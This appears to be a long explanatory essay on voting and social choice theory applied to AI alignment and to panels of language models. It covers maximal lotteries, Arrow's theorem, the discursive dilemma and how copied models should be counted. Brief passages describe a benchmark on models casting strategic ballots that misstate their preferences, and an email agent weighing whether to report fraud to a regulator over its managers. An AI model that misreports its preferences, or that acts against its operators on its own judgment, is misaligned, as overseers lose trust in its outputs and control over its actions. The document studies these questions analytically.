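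Lotteries become interesting when majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45. No reward score can match all three majorities, because scores rank the answers in a single order. The maximal lottery picks A 57 percent of the time, C 29 percent and B 14 percent. Against any single answer, its expected wins and losses cancel. Against A, for example, the expected loss from drawing B equals the expected gain from drawing C.

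*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards such a lottery. Training becomes a game in which two models each produce an answer and a model of the annotators' preferences picks the winner. Developers can't list every possible answer, so they train the model against versions of itself until no opponent can beat it on average. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, regardless of which pairs annotators compare and how heavily training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

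The guarantee covers the worst case, so another method can do better in a particular case. Suppose the 60 percent in the footbridge example value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40 percent value B at 1 and A at 0. B's average utility is then 0.94 and A's is 0.6. If annotators make no errors, the maximal lottery still picks A every time, while the Borda rule picks B if C comes up often enough.

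Nash learning has other drawbacks. It needs a model that can compare any two answers, and it trains against an opponent that keeps changing. Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, however close they are. When preferences form a cycle, two users who ask the same moral question may get opposite answers by chance. Anyone who fitted an ethical utility to such a model would be looking for an ordering that the training method is designed not to create.

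A single lottery for everyone can also serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the method to products that have some information about their users. Their algorithm gives users different lotteries depending on which groups they belong to, and it achieves the same guarantee within every group, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Tailoring results to groups is plainly an improvement for coffee, but it is more controversial to give religious and secular users different verdicts on euthanasia. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance.

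### Which annotators gain influence

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied whose preferences the chosen answers serve. They assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and considered a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities that Bradley–Terry training predicts. On average, such a model benefits or harms each person exactly as much as a lottery that draws one annotator at random for every question and gives the answer that annotator picks.

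The equivalence comes from the same equation as the Borda theorem. In the footbridge example, training gets the vote between A and B wrong, but the errors cancel across pairs, and A still wins 60 percent of all its comparisons. When utilities are sums of features, people's average welfare depends only on these totals.

An annotator's influence in this lottery depends on their share of the judgments on a given kind of question and on how decisively they choose. Somebody who labels twice as many medical dilemmas is twice as likely to be drawn for one. An annotator who picks A 95 percent of the time moves the result nine times as far from an even split as one who picks it 55 percent of the time. People therefore have a reason to exaggerate, since someone who leans only slightly towards rejecting the push gains influence by rejecting it in every comparison. But if all annotators already choose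 without errors, nobody can gain by misreporting.

The equivalence holds for a model that uses the predicted probabilities unchanged. With β above 1, the people on the losing side get less than the lottery would give them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their theory to data on kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in five countries. Standard training and choosing the answers with the highest total utility both left some of these annotators worse off than picking answers at random would have. The researchers could prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone, which in effect gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. This lowered average welfare, mostly because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to satisfy without making others worse off.

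People's judgments conflict more on some subjects than on others. When deciding who should receive kidneys or donated food, people mostly agreed about which features count in a recipient's favour but differed over how much they count. On self-driving cars and chatbot answers, they often wanted opposite things, so no single model could satisfy everyone.

The estimates of each person's preferences are rough. They correctly predicted only 60 percent of a person's other choices in the self-driving car dilemmas, where guessing would get 50 percent right, and 75 percent for the chatbot answers. The study is therefore more convincing about how influence works than about exactly whose preferences lose out.

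A company that records who made each judgment can change these weights deliberately. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that adjusting each annotator's share of the judgments on each question can produce a model that follows any weighted average of the annotators' preferences. Without those records, the weights depend by default on whom the company recruits and how it assigns tasks.

### Attributing the result to the public

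Even if the 60–40 split in the footbridge example perfectly represented a country's views, the model's verdict would still depend on the company's procedure.

| Procedure | Preferred answer |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training, C more than a fifth of the pool | B (both sides) |
| Bradley–Terry training, C less than a fifth of the pool | A (rejects) |
| Majority labels, then training | A |
| Maximal lottery | A |
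| A random annotator's favourite | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

In every row, the model's preference comes from the public, since the company added no judgment of its own about the push. But the company chose the rule and the pool, perhaps without realising that either choice affected the model's ethics. A critic who finds the model evasive in the first row therefore can't simply blame the public, most of whom wanted a verdict.

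We can't choose between A and B by asking which resembles people's judgments, because A matches the majority's favourite and B is the answer that nobody ranks last. People who consent to the use of their judgments also haven't thereby consented to a voting rule.

A developer could test how much its procedure matters by aggregating the same comparisons under several rules and with different pools of answers. If the model's stance on a question stays the same, the annotators' judgments are probably enough to explain it. If the stance changes, whoever picked the rule or supplied the answers also influenced it, including the developers of any language model that wrote those answers.

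## What happens when voting rules are applied to a set of models

Developers already combine several models' answers into one. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes systems that take a majority vote on open-ended questions and average the models' scores when the answer is a number. Other systems give more weight to models that report more confidence. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) merges several models' ethical ratings of real-life dilemmas, giving more weight to models it estimates to be more reliable. It also assumes that such dilemmas rarely have an objectively correct answer. Without one, a model can be rated reliable only if it agrees with the others, so models that disagree have less influence on the result.

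Social choice theorists have found many side effects of this kind in voting rules for people, and their theorems also hold when the voters are models. Which theorem applies depends on whether each model submits a ranking of the options, an ideal answer on a scale, a utility for each option, or yes-or-no judgments on connected questions.

### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Suppose a hospital asks three models how to allocate its last intensive-care bed: by lottery, to the sickest patient or to the youngest.

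| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Lottery | Sickest | Youngest |
| Model 2 | Sickest | Youngest | Lottery |
| Model 3 | Youngest | Lottery | Sickest |

By two votes to one, the lottery beats the sickest, the sickest beats the youngest, and the youngest beats the lottery. Each model's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. The outcome then depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order can choose the policy. If the hospital first compares the lottery with the sickest and then compares the winner with the youngest, the youngest patient gets the bed. If it starts with the sickest and the youngest, the lottery wins.

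Three models that ranked three options at random would produce a cycle in one case out of 18. Real models agree more than random rankings would. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, eight models each favored the same patient profile over every other, so that profile would win any majority vote among them. Cycles could still occur among the lower-ranked profiles. For some of the models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two standard ways of turning pairwise choices into a ranking gave different orders.

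A model's choices also may not yield a ranking to aggregate, as with 24 of the 60 sets that Wasson and colleagues collected. Chawla and colleagues describe a model that switches between orderings as a "parliament of thoughts". If they are right, a panel of three models resembles a vote among three parliaments, each of which can produce a cycle by itself.

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could avoid the problem. The procedure has to turn the voters' rankings of a fixed list of options into a collective result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for it:

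- *Unrestricted domain*: it works for every possible combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
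- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.

Arrow proved that with a finite number of voters and more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Pairwise majority voting fails only the second condition. The Borda rule always gives a ranking but fails the fifth. Suppose each of four options gets 4 points for every first place, 3 for every second, 2 for every third and 1 for every last. This orders the options the same way as their average share of wins. Model 1 ranks them A, B, C, D, and two other models rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If Model 1 now moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although every model still ranks A and B in the same order.

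A voter who wants A to win can make this change on purpose. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models do this. It gives a model a preference ranking, the other voters' ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties. One version of the prompt adds that honest voting is important for collective decisions, and another asks for the ballot that produces the best achievable winner. If a model votes strategically, the panel counts a ballot that differs from the model's preferences.

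### Ways round the theorem

The five conditions can't all hold at once, so a panel has to give one up. Requiring strict collective preferences to be transitive, but not ties, gains almost nothing. Allan Gibbard showed that every procedure meeting this weaker requirement and the other conditions gives some group of voters control whenever its members agree, and gives each member a veto. Giving up independence makes the Borda rule available, but the winner then depends on which other options are included and on whether the models' votes match their actual preferences.

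A panel can also collect more information than a ranking contains. In *median grading*, each voter gives every option a grade, and the option with the highest median grade wins. This satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions that apply to grades. The three models that disagree about the hospital bed might grade the policies like this:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
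| Lottery | Excellent | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Sickest | Good | Excellent | Terrible | Good |
| Youngest | Poor | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The models' rankings are the same as before, but there is no cycle and the sickest patient gets the bed. This only works if the models use the grades in the same way. If Model 3 grades more harshly, so that its "acceptable" means what the others call "excellent", correcting for this by raising all of its grades two steps gives every policy a median of "good" and produces a three-way tie. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed the best-known rule of this type, insist that voters need a common language of grades. If voters' standards may differ without limit, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

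Models use scales differently. In the European survey comparison by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large stood out for choosing the middle of the scale. The panel's organiser would have to find out whether such a model holds moderate views or avoids extreme answers regardless of its views.

### Ideal points on one question

The remaining option is to give up unrestricted domain. If some combinations of rankings never occur, majority voting may always produce a ranking. A model has *single-peaked* preferences if it ranks one answer on a scale highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same scale, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the median voter's top answer first.

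For instance, three models might rate from 0 to 5 how acceptable it is to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, with ideal answers of 1, 2 and 4. In a majority vote, the median answer of 2 beats any higher answer, because the first two models prefer it, and any lower answer, because the last two do. The median is also less sensitive to exaggeration than the average. If the third model reports 5 instead of 4, the median stays at 2, while the average rises from 2.33 to 2.67.

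With an even number of models, there may be no single median, and majority voting can fail to give a consistent ranking. Hervé Moulin's solution is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed ballot. If four models have ideal answers of 1, 2, 4 and 5, a phantom at 3 makes 3 the winner, and a phantom at 0 makes 2 the winner. Whoever sets the phantom's ballot therefore decides the outcome when the models are evenly divided.

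### Ideal points on several questions

Moral surveys usually ask more than one question, so the obvious extension is to take the median on each question separately. Kenneth Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) considers a similar procedure, in which a legislature votes on one dimension at a time.

Suppose three models judge three statements from Seror's survey, on withholding the truth, using personal data without consent and restricting people's autonomy. A score of 0 means rejecting the statement and 1 means accepting it. Each model accepts a different statement and rejects the other two, so their ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On every question two models answer 0 and one answers 1, so the question-by-question median is (0, 0, 0), which rejects all three statements.

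If a model's utility depends only on the distance from its ideal point, as in Seror's estimated utilities when the weights are equal, all three models would rather have a different result. The point (0, 0, 0) is at distance 1 from each of them. The compromise (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is nearer to all three:

distance = √( (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² ) ≈ 0.82

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) uses the same three points to show that the question-by-question median can pick a point when another would be at least as good for every voter and better for one. This can't happen with only two questions and an odd number of voters, according to results collected in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020). A developer who tried the rule on two questions would therefore not see the problem that can arise with three or more.

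Rejecting all three statements is still defensible, since two models support each rejection. But the models agree that rejecting all three is bad, and no rule can follow both the majority on each statement and this shared judgment. The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the voters' ideal points, follows the shared judgment. It always lies in the region between the ideal points, and in this case it is the compromise. However, it protects less well against voters who misreport their ideal points.

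Wojtowicz and colleagues study question-by-question voting for combining people's judgments of AI behaviour. Each person votes on every decision the model might face, and the count ignores how strongly anyone feels. The researchers prove that nobody can gain by lying under this rule, and that if all voters have identical preferences, the model does what they want. These guarantees don't ensure that voters with different preferences get a compromise they would all prefer.

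The compromise isn't stable under majority voting, either. The table lists how far each model's ideal point is from four positions.

| Position | Distance from Model 1 | Distance from Model 2 | Distance from Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | 0.28 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Models 1 and 2 outvote Model 3 to replace the first position with the second. Models 1 and 3 then vote to replace the second with the third, and Models 2 and 3 vote to replace the third with the fourth. After these three majority votes, the panel ends with the fourth position, which every model ranks below the first.

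McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when voters decide on several dimensions at once, almost all positions generally belong to a single majority cycle. Someone who controls the sequence of votes can therefore lead the voters from nearly any position to nearly any other. The proof requires only that each voter's utility is continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Charles Plott described the main exception in 1967. A position can survive every majority vote if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions from it, but such symmetry is rare.

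In practice, the danger is smaller than this suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller's *Limits on Agenda Control* uses the yolk, which in two dimensions is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is to steer votes away from the centre, and plausible sequences of votes usually end somewhere central. Seror's estimated ideal points for seven models lie close together, so even if the estimates reflect more than noise, manipulating a vote among those models would probably not move the outcome far.

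### Utilities without a common scale

Adding up the models' utilities would take account of how strongly each model prefers one option to another, and John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem seems to justify this approach.

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out, it has three conditions. The overall ranking of lotteries must obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Every individual's ranking must obey them too. Finally, if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it must be at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it must be better overall. The overall value of a lottery can then always take the form

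value = Σ over individuals i of [ Σ over outcomes x of p(x) × u(i, x) ]

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and u(i, x) is its *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility* for individual i, inferred from i's choices between lotteries. Suppose someone's best outcome has a utility of 1 and their worst has 0. If they are indifferent between getting a middling outcome for certain and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7.

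Harsanyi saw his theorem as a proof of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that it shows only that one should add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which needn't measure well-being. For example, a person might get half as much well-being from a middling outcome as from the best one, but still prefer it to most gambles because they dislike risk. Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) traces the objection to the claim that expected utility theory is ordinal, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion requires a cardinal measure.

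Greaves defends Harsanyi on this point by arguing that, before decision theory, the word "well-being" had no precise scale on which one outcome could be half as good as another. If that is right, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague quantity exact, not confusing two different quantities.

The dispute about well-being hardly matters for a panel of models, because a model's ethical utility describes which outcomes it picks, whether or not those outcomes are good for it. A second objection, which Greaves accepts, matters much more. Each individual's utilities come from that individual's choices alone, so the same utilities multiplied by ten would describe those choices equally well. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports at most a weighted sum and doesn't supply the weights. Sen had already proved more generally that cardinal utilities don't avoid an impossibility like Arrow's unless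 they can also be compared between individuals.

The outcome can depend heavily on the weights. For example, one model might prefer option A to option B by 2 units, while two others prefer B to A by 0.5 units each.

| | Support for A | Support for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities as estimated | 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | A |
| Each model's range set to 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | B |

If the units come from the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model picks A 88 percent of the time and each of the others picks B 62 percent of the time. These percentages measure how predictable a model's choices are, not how much moral weight it gives the question. Liu and colleagues found that DPO makes models answer more decisively, so a company could use it to give its model more influence over a raw sum of utilities.

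Setting every model's range to 1 removes this advantage, and with only two options it gives the same result as a majority vote. With more options, adding one that no model would choose can change the winner, because each model's range depends on the best and worst options on the list. Suppose the panel adds option C. The two models that prefer B rate C 10 units below B, and the first model rates C the same as B. For each of the two models, the preference for B over A shrinks to 0.05, while the first model's preference for A over B is still 1. A now wins, although no model's original ratings of A and B have changed.

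Harsanyi's theorem doesn't directly cover these utilities, because they come from how often a model picks an outcome and not from its choices between lotteries. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the theorem to justify weighted sums of people's utilities in AI training, and they leave the weights to a social planner. Someone would also have to choose the weights for a panel of models, since more data on the models' choices won't determine them.

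### Judgments with reasons

Panels often have to explain their verdicts. Suppose three models judge a case in which an AI agent that handles a company's email finds signs of fraud. The rule is that the agent should alert the regulator if and only if the evidence is strong and the managers would ignore it.

| | Is the evidence strong? | Would the managers ignore it? | Should the agent alert the regulator? |
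|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model applies the rule correctly, but the majority's answers contradict it. The agent stays silent if the panel votes on the conclusion, but alerts the regulator if the panel votes on the two reasons and then applies the rule. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the *discursive dilemma*. In one of their examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three reject the plan.

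List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose two or more voters judge at least two independent propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. Each voter's judgments are *complete* (for every proposition, the voter accepts either it or its negation), *consistent* (never both) and *deductively closed* (the voter accepts whatever follows from accepted propositions). No procedure can then guarantee collective judgments with the same three properties while meeting these conditions:

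- *Universal domain*: it accepts every combination of such judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter which voter made which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the collective judgment on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The result resembles Arrow's theorem, and List and Pettit compare the two in a companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*. Neither follows trivially from the other.

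Voting only on the reasons gives up systematicity. It works if everyone agrees which propositions are the reasons, but List and Pettit note that people often don't. Someone who is sure that the agent shouldn't contact the regulator may take this as evidence that the case for doing so is weak. Appointing one model to settle contradictions gives up anonymity. Requiring a large majority gives up completeness. With k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, consistency is guaranteed if the panel accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of the voters support. In the fraud case k is 3, so a panel of three models would have to be unanimous. The models aren't unanimous on any of the three questions, so the panel would reach no judgment on any of them.

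The last option is to bring the voters' opinions closer together. If the voters can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, majority voting is consistent and follows the judgments of the voter in the middle. Discussion might help create such an order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that it sometimes does for people's preferences.

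Discussion between models can change the verdict as well as the pattern of disagreement. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical models discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds. For all six models tested, the groups ended up more willing than a single copy to break a moral norm for the greater good. A vote among identical copies should only repeat what one copy would say, apart from random variation, so the shift must come from the discussion. Factors that explain similar shifts in groups of people didn't account for it. A panel that discusses a question before voting may avoid a contradiction, but its result no longer summarises the models' initial views.

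### From the models back to the people

Even with a flawless voting rule and consistent voters, a panel of models can decide against most of the people whose views the models reflect, as in the earlier example with 25 annotators. The same can happen with three models that each adopt the majority view of a different group of three people.

| | The people's answers | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
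| Model 1 | Yes, yes, no | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes, yes, no | Yes |
| Model 3 | No, no, no | No |
| Total | 4 yes, 5 no | 2 yes, 1 no |

The models vote yes by two to one, but the people they represent favor no by five to four. The first two models' votes each leave out one person who disagrees, and the third model's vote counts the same as the others even though everyone it represents agrees. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* describes an existing system with this structure, in which groups of AI agents vote internally and each group sends a representative to report the result.

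The gap can grow with the number of voters. When the groups are equal in size, an answer can win with just over half of the people in just over half of the groups, which is barely more than a quarter of all the people if there are many large groups. If at least three-quarters of the people agree on an answer, no other answer can win the models' vote. A panel of models that followed their annotators in this way could therefore replace a vote among those annotators on questions where they agree this strongly.

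On questions that divide people more closely, the majority of models would usually match the majority of people if every model learned from a large random sample of the same public. The samples would divide in nearly the same way as the public. But the models should then mostly agree with each other, so one model would match the majority of people almost as often as three would.

A better solution is for each model to output how its people were divided. In the example, the shares of yes answers are 2/3, 2/3 and 0, and their average is 4/9, the same as the result of the direct vote. If the groups differ in size, larger groups need more weight. This works because an average can be taken in two stages without changing the result, which is not true in general of majorities or medians. The comparability problem also disappears, since the unit is now a person and each person counts once.

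Current models aren't reliable enough for this because their outputs tend to underrepresent minority views. A developer who knows how the annotators voted should average those votes directly, and needs the models only for questions the annotators weren't asked.

Real models also don't get their answers from annotators alone, and if several models learned from the same people, the panel counts those people more than once. A two-to-one vote among three commercial models is evidence of what two of them choose. Drawing any conclusion about the public from that vote would require knowing whose judgments shaped each model and how their opinions were divided, and companies seldom disclose this.

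### Who chooses the rule

Everything so far assumes that a person picks the rule. Increasingly, people ask a model to reconcile their preferences without naming a rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, August 2026) tested how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus handle such requests.

In each case, two users had rated the same five options and needed a joint recommendation. Du concentrated on cases in which two established rules disagree. One picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other, known as "least misery", picks the option whose lower rating is highest. In one of Du's cases the ratings were:

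| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, but the first user would dislike it. D gives both users a 4. When the users left the choice of method to the model, GPT and Qwen recommended C, while Claude recommended D.

Du ran 600 such cases with invented ratings and 600 with real film ratings from the MovieLens website. In one version of the request the users didn't say who should choose the method, and in another they told the model to pick a reasonable one. The table gives the share of recommendations that matched the highest total. Nearly all the other recommendations matched least misery.

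| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented ratings, method not mentioned | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Invented ratings, model told to choose | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, method not mentioned | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, model told to choose | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When Du named a rule and told the models to apply it, they found the right option in all 1,500 trials, so lack of skill doesn't explain the differences. The models seem to have tendencies that vary with the setting rather than fixed rules, and the figures don't show that GPT follows a utilitarian rule and Claude an egalitarian one. GPT's share fell by 40 percentage points between the invented ratings and the film ratings, and repeating an identical request changed the recommendation in 8 percent of cases for GPT, 10 percent for Qwen and 20 percent for Claude. Du also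 warns that a recommendation can match a rule even if the model didn't follow it.

The models also rarely raised the question of method. When the users didn't mention it, the models recommended an option in 93 to 98 percent of the conflict cases. In a third version, the users said the model should not decide how to trade off their preferences, and the models made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 conflict cases. In almost all the others, they explained which option each approach would favour and asked the users to choose between the approaches. When both users had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 83 to 100 percent of cases, so they weren't just refusing to help.

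Du's models combined the preferences of two people, whose ratings the study treats as being on a common scale. A model that merges the answers of a whole panel would also have to choose how to combine them, with less reason to think that the scales match. If its operator doesn't specify a rule, the model will probably apply one without stating it, and the rule may change from one run to the next. The panel's verdicts would then depend on whether the rule favours the highest total or the least misery, even if nobody at the company had chosen between them.

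Whoever sets up a panel has most of the authority in it. That person decides which options are on the list, in what order the models vote, how to scale their utilities, and whether they vote on reasons or conclusions. Each of these decisions changed the winner in at least one of the examples above, even though the voters' preferences stayed the same.

An operator can limit this power by publishing the rule before the models vote. If other reasonable rules would give a different winner, the operator can ask the people affected which rule they want, as the models did when Du's users kept the decision for themselves. Two people can agree on a rule in a short conversation, but a large public would need to vote on it, and someone would have to choose the rule for that vote too.

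## How to count models that are copies or share their training

Suppose Company X offers three nearly identical models and Companies Y and Z offer one each. A hospital asks all five whether to allocate its last intensive-care bed by lottery or give it to the sickest patient. X's models all choose the lottery, and the other two choose the sickest patient. Under majority rule, the same answers produce a three-to-two win for the lottery if each model has a vote, but a two-to-one loss if each company has one.

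### What counts as a voter

We could also count running copies, base models or users. Suppose X runs 12,000 copies of its models at any time, while Y and Z run 4,000 each. Y and Z both built their models by further training the same downloadable base model. The three companies have 60 million users between them, 35 percent of whom favour A.

| Unit | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
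| Running copy | 12,000 | 8,000 | A |
| Model | 3 | 2 | A |
| Company | 1 | 2 | B |
| Base model | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| User | 21 million | 39 million | B |

Counting every running copy gives more weight to companies with more customers or more chips, even though the answers of identical copies differ only by chance. Counting each version once gives more weight to companies that keep old models on sale after releasing new ones. Counting each company once avoids both problems but ignores real disagreement among a company's models. For instance, OpenAI's five models sometimes disagreed strongly in the stress test by Zhang and colleagues.

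If each base model gets one vote, someone has to decide how much retraining turns a model into a separate voter. Post-training can change a model's values, and distillation can transfer one model's tendencies to another with a different base.

A model's instructions matter too. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) combined five models with five sets of instructions, which told them to be, for example, utilitarian, Taoist or empathetic. The 25 combinations then judged one another's kindness. The instructions accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the scores, and the underlying model for 21 percent. On this measure, two products built on the same model can differ more than two companies' models do under the same instructions. The panel's organiser therefore has to specify each voter's instructions as well as its model, such as Claude or GPT.

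### Extra ballots and anonymity

*False-name voting* means casting several ballots under different names. It is a familiar problem in online polls, where people can easily create extra accounts. With models, it can happen without any deceit. A company that sells a small, a medium and a large model for ordinary commercial reasons gets three votes on any panel that gives each model one vote.

Anonymity, one of List and Pettit's conditions, stops anyone's ballot from counting for more because of who they are, so voting theorists usually regard it as a matter of fairness. But it also prevents a voting rule from adjusting for three ballots coming from the same company.

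No way of counting ballots avoids this problem. Suppose that in an anonymous vote between A and B, nobody gains by casting a second ballot and nobody does worse by voting than by staying at home. Once A has a supporter, another ballot for A can't raise A's chances, because that supporter would then gain by casting it. It can't lower them either, because a new supporter would then do better to stay at home. The same is true of B, so if both options have at least one ballot, A's chances must be the same whether it has one supporter or a million. A rule that also treats the two options alike must toss a coin whenever the voters disagree.

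If a panel gives weight to how many models support a view, it has to find out who controls each model. It could give each company one vote and divide it equally among the company's models, so that if company X has three models, each has a third of a vote. X could respond by moving two of them into separate subsidiaries, which would give each model a full vote if the panel counted subsidiaries as separate companies.

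The panel could instead compare the models' answers and give less weight to any model that nearly always agrees with another, much as Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to near-duplicate answers in reward training. This would catch duplicates whose owners are hidden, but it would also penalise Y and Z if they had reached the same moral views separately.

### Votes for minds that can be copied

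The problem of copied voters is older than today's chatbots. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, asked what would happen to "one person, one vote" if human minds could run as software and anyone could copy them. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have since considered the same problem for artificial minds.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that software can reproduce exactly and almost instantly wherever hardware is available, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. They leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. A new person has a claim to a new vote, while it is more natural for instances of the same person to share one vote. But copies that have different experiences will come to disagree, and there is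 no obvious moment at which they become separate voters.

Their later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), is more definite about elections, though it presents its ideas tentatively. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production of such minds. They accept that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence, but think practical reasons could still justify giving copies less political power. For example, if somebody makes thousands of copies illegally, limiting those copies' influence reduces the incentive to make them. They also suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities jointly.

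These arguments concern minds that matter morally in their own right, and nobody has shown that current language models do. The argument about incentives applies whether or not models have interests of their own. If a panel's verdict is worth money to X and each additional model brings another vote, X has a reason to release more models.

### Giving people their due and finding the right answer

How to treat duplicates depends on what the vote is for. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, distinguishes between voting to have a fair procedure and voting to identify the correct answer, if there is one.

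If the aim is fairness, the organiser has to decide who has a claim to be heard. Patients and their families clearly have a claim to be heard on how a hospital allocates beds. If the models have no interests of their own, they have no such claim, and their votes can matter only as substitutes for people's votes. X's three models then deserve more weight than Y's one only if they represent more people. Similarity is no reason to reduce anyone's share, just as two sisters who read the same newspaper and always vote alike still have two votes.

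If the aim is to find the right answer, a ballot matters only for the information it adds, and nobody is entitled to a vote. The organiser may ignore a bad judge and give extra weight to a good one. Similarity between judges matters here, because three judges who make all the same mistakes are no more informative than one.

The classic argument for using many judges is *Condorcet's jury theorem*, published in 1785. Karge lists its assumptions. Voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly. With an odd number of voters, the probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time in a group of three, 90 percent in a group of nine and about 98 percent in a group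 of 25.

The theorem also implies that a growing committee of voters who are each right less than half the time converges on the wrong answer, as Aksu (2026) notes in *Odds Law*. If each voter is right 40 percent of the time, the majority in a committee of nine is right only 27 percent of the time.

Models that share training text, annotators or teachers don't decide independently. A standard way to express this is the *effective number of votes*. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

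effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

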